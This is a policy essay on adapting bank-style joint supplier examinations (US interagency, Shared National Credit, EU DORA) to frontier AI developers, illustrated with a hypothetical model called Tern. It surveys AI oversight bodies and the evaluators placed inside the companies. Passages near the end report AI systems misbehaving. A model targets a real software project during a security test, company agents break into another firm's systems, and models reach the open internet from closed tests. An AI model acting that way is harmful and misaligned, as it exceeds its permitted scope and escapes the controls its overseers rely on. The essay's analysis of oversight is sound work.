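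The agencies pay for the examination and may not charge the supplier. Each agency may still examine the supplier on its own. Banks remain responsible for their own risks, so a bad report may force a bank to act even if the supplier does nothing. The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight* describes a recent joint statement in which the three main bank regulators said they could also take action directly against a supplier that caused unsafe practices at a bank.

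It is hard to tell how well these examinations work. The statement also acknowledges that community banks have trouble getting basic information from their suppliers, even though the agencies have examined suppliers for decades. Banks and financial technology firms asked for closer supervision of suppliers in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026). Their main complaint was that suppliers make it difficult to switch, which has more to do with market power than safety. But the examinations evidently haven't given small banks all the information they want. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that the OCC has asked whether it should share parts of its supplier reports with more banks.

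### The regulator without a right of entry

The NCUA sits on the council but has no authority of its own to examine suppliers. Congress gave it that power temporarily in a law meant to prepare financial institutions for the year 2000. The agency asks for the power back in *Third Party Vendor Authority*.

The gap mattered in November 2023, when a cyber incident hit a company that provided cloud and disaster recovery services to credit unions. The company had no duty to give the NCUA information. The agency couldn't get any from the banking regulators either, because the company served mainly credit unions, according to RegReport's *OIG report NCUA needs to mature its cyber threat info sharing processes* (2025). CeFPro Connect describes a ransomware attack, probably the same incident, that disrupted 60 small credit unions.

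The Government Accountability Office (GAO) repeated in May 2025 that Congress should consider giving the NCUA this power, partly because credit unions now buy AI from outside suppliers. The NCUA's chairman replied that the power might reduce the services available to credit unions and create new financial and operational risks for them. NAFCU, a credit union trade association, objected to the cost, which credit unions would ultimately pay. It suggested that Congress could make the banking regulators share their reports with the NCUA instead.

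Sharing examinations would be cheaper, and it would probably work for a supplier with thousands of bank customers. It would not have helped in 2023, when the banking regulators had nothing to share. A medical regulator that relied entirely on bank regulators' examinations of AI developers would likewise have no examination to use for a developer that sold mostly to hospitals. Each participating regulator therefore needs a legal right to ask for an examination, even if it never carries one out.

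### One review of a loan held by many banks

A loan of $900 million is often too large for one bank, so several banks each lend part of it. Before 1977, examiners at different banks could have reached different conclusions about the same borrower. Under the Shared National Credit programme, which began that year, one interagency team reviews the loan, and the team's grade applies to every bank with a share.

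The programme now covers loans of at least $100 million that three or more unrelated institutions share (OCC, *Shared National Credit Report*, 2025). In 2025 it covered $6.9 trillion in lending to 6,857 borrowers, or about $1 billion per borrower (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Risk for Big Bank Loans Still Moderate, US Regulators Say*, 2026). The teams read only some of the files, concentrating on borrowers in difficulty and on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue 2025 Shared National Credit Program report*, 2026).

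The share of lending that needed close attention fell from 9.1% to 8.6%, but the fall doesn't show whether the programme made banks more careful or only recorded what they would have done anyway. Researchers could test this by comparing loans just above and just below the $100 million threshold, as long as banks hadn't adjusted the size of their loans to avoid a review.

The programme shows that agencies can accept one team's judgement of the same loan year after year. A borrower who can't repay is a problem for every bank that holds the loan, but an AI model that invents a number may be a nuisance in one use and dangerous in another. A team examining AI could therefore share its measurements more easily than its grades.

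### European teams for banks and their suppliers

The ECB supervises each of the euro area's largest banks through a joint supervisory team. An ECB official coordinates the team, which includes staff from the national authorities of the countries where the bank operates. The ECB makes the main decisions, so this model would suit a consolidated AI regulator that wanted to borrow staff from sector regulators.

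The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is closer to a shared examination. It covers technology suppliers that European banks, insurers and investment firms depend on. The three European Supervisory Authorities run it, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets. Their *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) explains how they divide the work.

Financial firms send their national regulators a register of the suppliers they use. Each year the three agencies use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical, considering how many firms depend on a supplier and how easily they could replace it. One agency becomes the Lead Overseer for each critical supplier. It works through a joint examination team, which includes staff from national regulators and has a coordinator from one of the EU agencies. In practice, the three agencies have pooled their own staff in a single directorate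 to work as "one team".

The team assesses the supplier's risks every year and gives it a plan of the coming examinations. It can demand information, investigate a particular subject across several suppliers, or inspect one in depth. The Lead Overseer then issues recommendations and checks whether the supplier follows them. National regulators see the relevant findings and use them when they supervise their own banks. They must also tell the overseers about serious supplier problems they notice at a bank.

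Suppliers pay fees that cover the overseers' full costs, according to Mondaq's *ESAs publish guide on DORA oversight activities*. A supplier that isn't on the list can apply to join it for a fee of €50,000, according to EBA's *DORA oversight*.

The overseers can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate, but the supplier doesn't have to follow their recommendations. If it ignores one, the law lets national regulators, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. If the supplier is a cloud company that runs half a bank's systems, the suspension might do more harm than the original fault.

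The first list has 19 suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Looking Back To Navigate Forward*. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. An AI developer with its researchers, computers and model weights in California would raise the same doubt.

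There is little public evidence yet about what the teams have changed. The available figures mostly describe the problem the teams are meant to reduce. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29% of which began with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. There is no earlier year to compare these figures with.

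### A shared examination of Tern's developer

Bank regulators are already trying to examine frontier AI through its customers. In May the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision said that regulators were considering how to approach Anthropic's Mythos model (Roland, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic’s Mythos AI, Bowman says*, 2026). By October three American regulators, the ECB and the Bank of England were all questioning banks about advanced AI (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The three EU agencies issued a statement on frontier AI in July that tells financial firms what to expect of developers but puts no new duties on the developers themselves (Mondaq, *Frontier AI And DORA*).

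But banks can't show their regulators what happens inside the developer. The table outlines one possible shared examination that could show them this, and lists the arrangement each part comes from.

| | Shared examination of Tern's developer | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the developers | The participating regulators, from yearly registers of the models their sectors use; any model with dangerous abilities also qualifies | DORA's registers, with an addition for models that have no customers yet |
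| Who leads | A permanent central team, joined by staff on loan from the bank, medical and energy regulators | DORA's joint examination teams |
| Who signs | The team's leader, with any regulator's disagreement attached | American supplier examinations, without the need for consensus |
| Who acts | Each regulator on the firms in its sector; one named agency on the developer | Partly both; neither was designed for dangers outside finance |
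| Who pays | Developers, through a levy set by law | DORA's fees |

The central team should be permanent because agencies that took turns leading could not easily hand over the specialised equipment and skills that AI testing requires. Staff on loan from sector regulators would make the team's findings more useful to those sectors, but the regulators may recall their best people when they get busy. DORA's rules address this risk. According to GraceGRC's *RTS joint examination teams*, the Lead Overseer should consult the other authorities to make sure they will provide the staff they have promised.

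Suppose the team spends two months at the developer. Among other things, it finds that when a form lacks a number, Tern makes one up 2% of the time. The medical regulator knows of a hospital that gives Tern 5,000 notes a month with a missing weight or test result, so it can expect Tern to invent about 100 numbers a month there. If pharmacists catch 95% of them, five a month will affect a patient's dose. The regulator may well tell the hospital to stop using Tern for doses until the notes are complete.

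The bank's regulator starts with the same 2% but has to ask who is refused a loan because of it and whether those customers can get the decision corrected. It already has some guidance for this. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that sorts banks' AI uses into four risk levels, with instant credit decisions near the top, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The OCC also warns in the framework that a person who just clicks "approve" is not providing real oversight. The energy regulator might decide to do nothing if it finds that engineers check every number before using it.

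All three regulators could do their part without knowing how to test a frontier model, but they would need to know exactly what the central team had measured. The common report would therefore have to contain at least the following.

| Contents | Why another regulator needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact version, with its standing instructions, tools and safety settings | To check that the hospital uses the same one |
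| The records, staff and unreleased models the team saw, and anything the developer refused to show | To judge what the team could have missed |
| The tasks, the number of attempts and the margin of error | To tell a safe model from a weak test |
| Measurements, kept separate from grades | To apply its own standard to the same number |
| What the team did not test | To know where its own tests have to begin |
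| The changes that would make each finding lapse | To know when to stop relying on it |
| Repairs the developer has promised, with dates and the name of whoever will check them | To decide whether its firms can wait |

The list of what the team did not test is probably the easiest to neglect. If the team tested Tern's medical knowledge only in English, a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients should be able to learn that without calling the team.

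### Secrets and updates

The findings would be more dangerous to share than those on a bank's software supplier. If the team discovers a way round Tern's safeguards, the medical regulator needs to know that the safeguards can fail and how often, but not the method, which would help an attacker. The team could keep such details on its own secure computers, where one cleared person from each regulator could read them.

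The American division into open and confidential sections is a good start, but an AI version should let potential customers read the open part. A hospital can use the findings most easily before it signs a contract and retrains its staff. The law would have to allow this explicitly, and developers would probably object that a competitor could pose as a customer.

Updates are a harder problem because American technology suppliers get a full examination every 24, 36 or 48 months, depending on their risk, with at least one lighter review in between. Tern's developer could replace its model before examiners signed their first report. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* warns that a supplier can switch the model underneath a product without a new contract, so customers may not notice.

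Some findings would stay valid longer than others. An update to Tern doesn't change who guards the building or who can stop a release, so the team could check those once a year. The team should repeat its measurements of the model after every significant update, preferably before customers receive it.

Suppose an update raises the share of missing numbers that Tern invents from 2% to 5%. The central team reruns 300 forms with missing numbers and raises the alarm if Tern invents 11 or more. This test would catch the change almost nine times in ten. If nothing had changed, it would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. A hospital that ran only 50 forms and raised the alarm at four invented numbers would catch the change about one time in four. At the hospital in the earlier example, the update would increase the number of invented figures that get past the pharmacists from five a month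 to about 12.

A central retest would still miss faults that appear only in real hospital notes. A duty like DORA's to report problems upwards would help with these, because the central team would see the complaints from all three sectors together.

### Mistakes, disputes and powers

If three regulators rely on one team, they will all repeat its mistakes, and outside tests of AI models have already gone badly wrong. American agencies guard against this by keeping the right to examine a supplier independently. For AI, that right would be of little use to a regulator that had nobody able to do the examination.

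A cheaper check is for a second group to repeat some of the tests. Suppose the team ran 200 tests and made a mistake in 20 of them. If the second group repeated 20 tests chosen at random, it would have an 89% chance of including at least one faulty test. If the team made only four mistakes, the chance would be about 35%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a careless team but may well miss a single serious error. The second group should also choose some tests where a mistake would be especially harmful, and write a few new ones.

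Disputes would probably be more common than in banking because the regulators want different things. Under the American rule that all agencies must agree to a poor rating, a developer could block or delay the result by winning over one of them. The banking agencies accept this rule because a poor rating may lead them to act together. An AI team could avoid most of the problem by reporting its findings without an overall rating. If it reported that Tern invents 2% of missing numbers, the medical regulator could find that unacceptable while the energy regulator did not. If the regulators disputed the 2% figure, the team could repeat the test with both sides watching, and publish both views if they still disagreed.

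The most serious weakness is that an examination changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. The medical regulator can tell hospitals to stop using Tern, and the bank and energy regulators can do the same in their sectors. That might make the developer fix a fault, but not if most of its revenue came from elsewhere or the model had no customers yet.

Some agency therefore needs power over the developer itself. That agency could be small, since the central team would do the examining. But the law should require it to answer serious findings in writing within a fixed time, as the regulators of smaller banks must answer the CFPB within 60 days. In an emergency, it would have to answer within hours. The same duty would matter in Britain if the government created a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, as a parliamentary committee wants, because the institute's testers would then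 depend on that regulator to act on their findings.

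## How AI oversight bodies have worked so far

The shared examination of Tern's developer depended on a skilled team with a right to enter and an agency able to act on the team's findings. Most bodies that oversaw AI in 2026 lacked at least one of these.

A risky model may reach customers unchanged whether an oversight body lacks skill, is refused access or lacks legal power, so these problems can look alike from outside. They need different remedies. No law can produce people who know how to test a model. Gathering specialists in one agency may relieve a shortage of skill, but it takes a law or a contract to oblige a developer to let them in.

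| Body | How it gets access to frontier models | What it can make a developer do |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with each developer | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | By agreement with each developer | Nothing, though other parts of the government have restricted releases |
| EU AI Office | By law, for models offered in the EU | Hand over information and correct breaches, with fines since August 2026 |
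| US bank regulators | Mostly through the banks that use the models | Little directly, but they can make banks act |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | By contract | Nothing, but they can publish findings within limits |

### Skilled testers who have to ask

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of Britain's science department, probably has the best public record of skilled testing. In April it found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In May a newer version succeeded in six of ten. It also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had finished, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).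 With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be luck, but the first success on the second simulation is harder to attribute to luck.

AISI is also well funded. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. The British government announced another £120 million for AISI in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

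But this funding doesn't give AISI a right to test models. It gets access through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision when The Next Web covered it. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

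On 22 September both companies launched more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House had asked the companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Britain objected, and on 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he answered cautiously that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

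Critics drew different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 report. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". He wants compulsory tests. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

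Each of them may be right about a different kind of refusal. If a developer holds a model back for its own reasons, Britain could make testing a condition of selling the model there. Most developers would probably comply, although one that offered a model to only a few approved partners might decide not to sell it in Britain. If the American government told a developer not to share a model, a British law requiring testing would contradict that order, and Britain could do little except keep the model out. Only an agreement between the two governments would solve that. Merging Britain's regulators would not help with either kind of refusal.

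AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. It recently found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer refused to let AISI test a closed model, Britain might therefore have to wait about half a year to learn what such a model could do, and banks and hospitals would most need a warning during that time.

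### American control without a procedure

CAISI has far less money than AISI. At the $500,000 per person assumed in the earlier staffing example, $10 million would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computers. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, wrote in September that AISI had more overall capacity. Yet American testers seem to have better access to models. They reportedly received Mythos 5.1 when AISI did not, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews before release.

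In June an executive order provided for classified tests of frontier models and voluntary federal access before release, without compulsory licensing, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). That month, however, the government also imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both models. Eastland and Cook reported that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it.

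The controls on Anthropic were short-lived. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* cites a 30 June update in which the company said the government had lifted them. Fable 5 could then be released more widely, while Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

Both companies complained that the government's measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had found, but a developer would say that whether or not it was true. The complaint about procedure is easier to assess. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, so they are a poor fit for a fault that is just as dangerous when Americans use the model. If Tern had such a fault, a ban on foreign users would protect a hospital in Toronto but not one in Ohio, unless the developer switched the model off for everyone.

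The June measures show that a government without an AI regulator can stop a release quickly. The government had the power but no settled procedure for using it. A law could specify who decides, on what evidence and for how long, and how a developer can appeal. Creating a single agency would not be enough if other officials kept their own ways of intervening. For instance, the September request about British testers came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not from CAISI.

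States can also act after something has gone wrong. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, describing the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that no voluntary tester would see, but it is slow, and the company may have replaced the model before the trial.

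### Europe's AI Office

The European Union has given a central body, the AI Office, the legal power that AISI and CAISI lack. The office is part of the European Commission and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. National authorities oversee most uses of AI, a division much like the one the Tern example suggested.

The rules for developers and users start at different times. The Act treats AI used to assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but CRA notes that the high-risk duties apply only from December 2027. Until then, the office could enforce the Act against Tern's developer, but a bank using Tern to sort loan applications would not yet have most of its duties under the Act. The bank would still have to obey ordinary banking and data protection law.

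Four months is too short a time to judge how well the office uses its powers. The office also has little power over models that a developer keeps for itself or shares only with American partners, because the Act covers models that a company puts on the European market.

Other European officials still have to negotiate for access to models. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so its difficulties are weak evidence of how the office will fare. Also in September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

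### What bank examiners ask about AI

American bank regulators have well-established access to banks and power over them, but they are still working out how to examine AI. AI now comes up in every bank examination, according to one of three unnamed people quoted in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners ask banks to map where they use AI in higher-risk work, such as lending and checks against sanctions lists. They also ask whether a system can reach data it shouldn't, who has authority to shut it down, and how the bank would stop using a supplier whose system had a safety breach.

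*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the agencies' questions to banks as mainly fact-finding, since the agencies have not required particular practices. The questions are sensible and mostly about governance, which bank examiners already understand. But a bank could answer all of them well without anyone discovering that Tern makes up figures for missing incomes.

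The agencies' main written guidance on models doesn't cover Tern. On 17 April the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. It advises banks on how to build models, check them, and compare their estimates with actual outcomes.

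A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

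Suppose a bank has long used a statistical formula to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and replaces it with Tern. The guidance covered the formula but doesn't cover Tern, even though the bank's staff understood the formula fairly well and understand Tern much less. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the bank's general risk management still has to cover excluded tools. But American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out for themselves what this means for agentic AI.

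The consultancy CRA finds the omission understandable, because telling banks that the same principles apply would give them little practical help. It also warns that the boundary is blurred, since agentic systems often contain traditional models. In April the agencies said they would ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The OCC's November framework for examiners partly fills the gap.

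Merging the three bank regulators would not have prevented them from leaving generative AI out of their guidance, because they wrote it together. They needed methods for examining generative AI, and in April they apparently didn't think they had any good enough to publish.

SR 26-2 also advises banks to understand the design, data and performance of models they buy, but accepts that suppliers may keep some of this secret. CRA thinks small banks will struggle to get enough information from a large supplier and suggests that they pool their checks. Tern's customers would have the same difficulty, which is one more reason for a shared examination of its developer.

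There is little evidence about the regulators' own skills. The Government Accountability Office reported in May 2025 that financial regulators had told it they were assessing the risks of AI. That shows they were paying attention, but not how well they could test a model. A year later the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, was still asking whether its guidance was "fit for the future". PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption* reports that she asked in the same month whether bankers felt comfortable discussing new technology with their supervisors. Their openness matters because an examiner who is still learning depends heavily on what banks are willing to explain.

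### Britain's existing regulators

Four of the regulators that oversee AI in Britain, covering competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum can help its members avoid giving companies conflicting advice, but it has no legal powers of its own. The medicines and energy regulators are not members, so if Tern's update caused trouble at a British bank, hospital and power grid, only the bank's conduct regulator would be represented there.

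Most of the evidence on British regulators' AI skills still comes from DSIT's 2023 assessment and the complaints that Parliament's human rights committee heard this year. The committee also called the law "patchy and confused", and better-trained staff would not help a regulator that has no legal authority over a harm.

OpenAI wants AI-specific rules to replace the sector approach, with a central role for AISI. A developer may prefer dealing with one well-informed body to dealing with dozens, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the public would be better off. The human rights committee also wants AISI to have a basis in statute. That would make the institute harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee access unless the statute also required developers to provide it.

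The government's recent spending favours central bodies such as AISI over existing regulators. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a trade association's summary of the autumn budget, lists more than £415 million for AI security, including £120 million for AISI. Its highlights include no money for AI specialists at the regulators, who would have to interpret AISI's findings.

The largest item is a £165 million programme on AI and biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access, which is more than the government's share. Their contribution may well speed up research, but it also gives ministers a reason not to annoy the companies.

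### Evaluators inside the companies

AISI and CAISI have mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, noting that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo hoped to work inside developers itself, but its argument applies whoever does the work.

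METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already run an assessment broader than a release test. In early 2026 several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering them all. This was close to a horizontal examination, except that the companies took part voluntarily and approved which private information METR could disclose.

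In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's arrangement had started by 15 October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo, which has the largest announced team at OpenAI.

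| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
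| Publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Of the other three organisations at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

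Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December and stay for six weeks. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

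Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Internal messages could show an examiner whether anyone had objected to a release, which official documents may leave out.

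UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of keeping inspectors inside large banks. The team is smaller than the 15 to 20 people the Federal Reserve had for each giant bank in 2014. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. They could still examine a few subjects thoroughly, but their silence on other subjects would not be a reason for reassurance.

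Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Before the terms were settled, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more open in its talks, and METR can now publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. But contract-based access may end with the contract, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

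The largest gap is evaluators' lack of legal power. They can embarrass a developer by publishing their findings, but they can't order it to do anything. Transluce cannot even publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though such use may create some of the risks that no sector regulator covers. Its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee ignored a serious finding about one of these models, the public might never learn of it. A law could require evaluators to send the same report to an agency with the power to act, which would be a much smaller change than building a government examination team.

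### When the test itself goes wrong

Giving testers access to a model also creates danger, because they often need to use it without its normal safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 tried and failed to attack a real software project during one of AISI's security tests. AISI and Anthropic investigated together, and AISI reran parts of the test and read the model's private reasoning to find out why it had continued. AISI could not have learned as much without Anthropic's cooperation.

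Developers have made similar mistakes. In September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. Kumari also describes weaknesses in tests of OpenAI's and Meta's models. Faulty test set-ups involving one contractor affected more than one laboratory.

These were failures of skill by people who already had access. A law that gave more testers the same access without checking their set-ups could make such incidents more common.

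The contractor's case is also relevant to whether one contractor should do all the testing. Suppose six developers each need outside tests, and any contractor has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If all six use the same contractor, there is a 10% chance that a fault affects all of them. If each uses a different contractor and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected rises to 47%, but the chance that all six are affected falls to one in a million. On average, 0.6 developers are affected per year in both cases.

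Concentration therefore makes faults less frequent but more widespread. It could also reduce the average number of developers affected if the shared team spent some of its savings on better checks. For example, people who did not build the test could try to break out of it before anyone put a model inside. If that halved the risk to 5%, the average would fall to 0.3. Six small contractors might each find such a check too expensive.

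METR's position raises the same issue, since it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can compare the two companies, but any blind spot in its methods would affect both. Apollo and Transluce also work at OpenAI, which gives some protection there as long as their methods differ from METR's.

When one tester finds a fault in its set-up, the others benefit only if they hear about it. Developers compete with one another, and a contractor that has made a mistake has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A central body could require testers to report such faults within days and could warn every laboratory that used the same set-up, even if it ran no tests itself.
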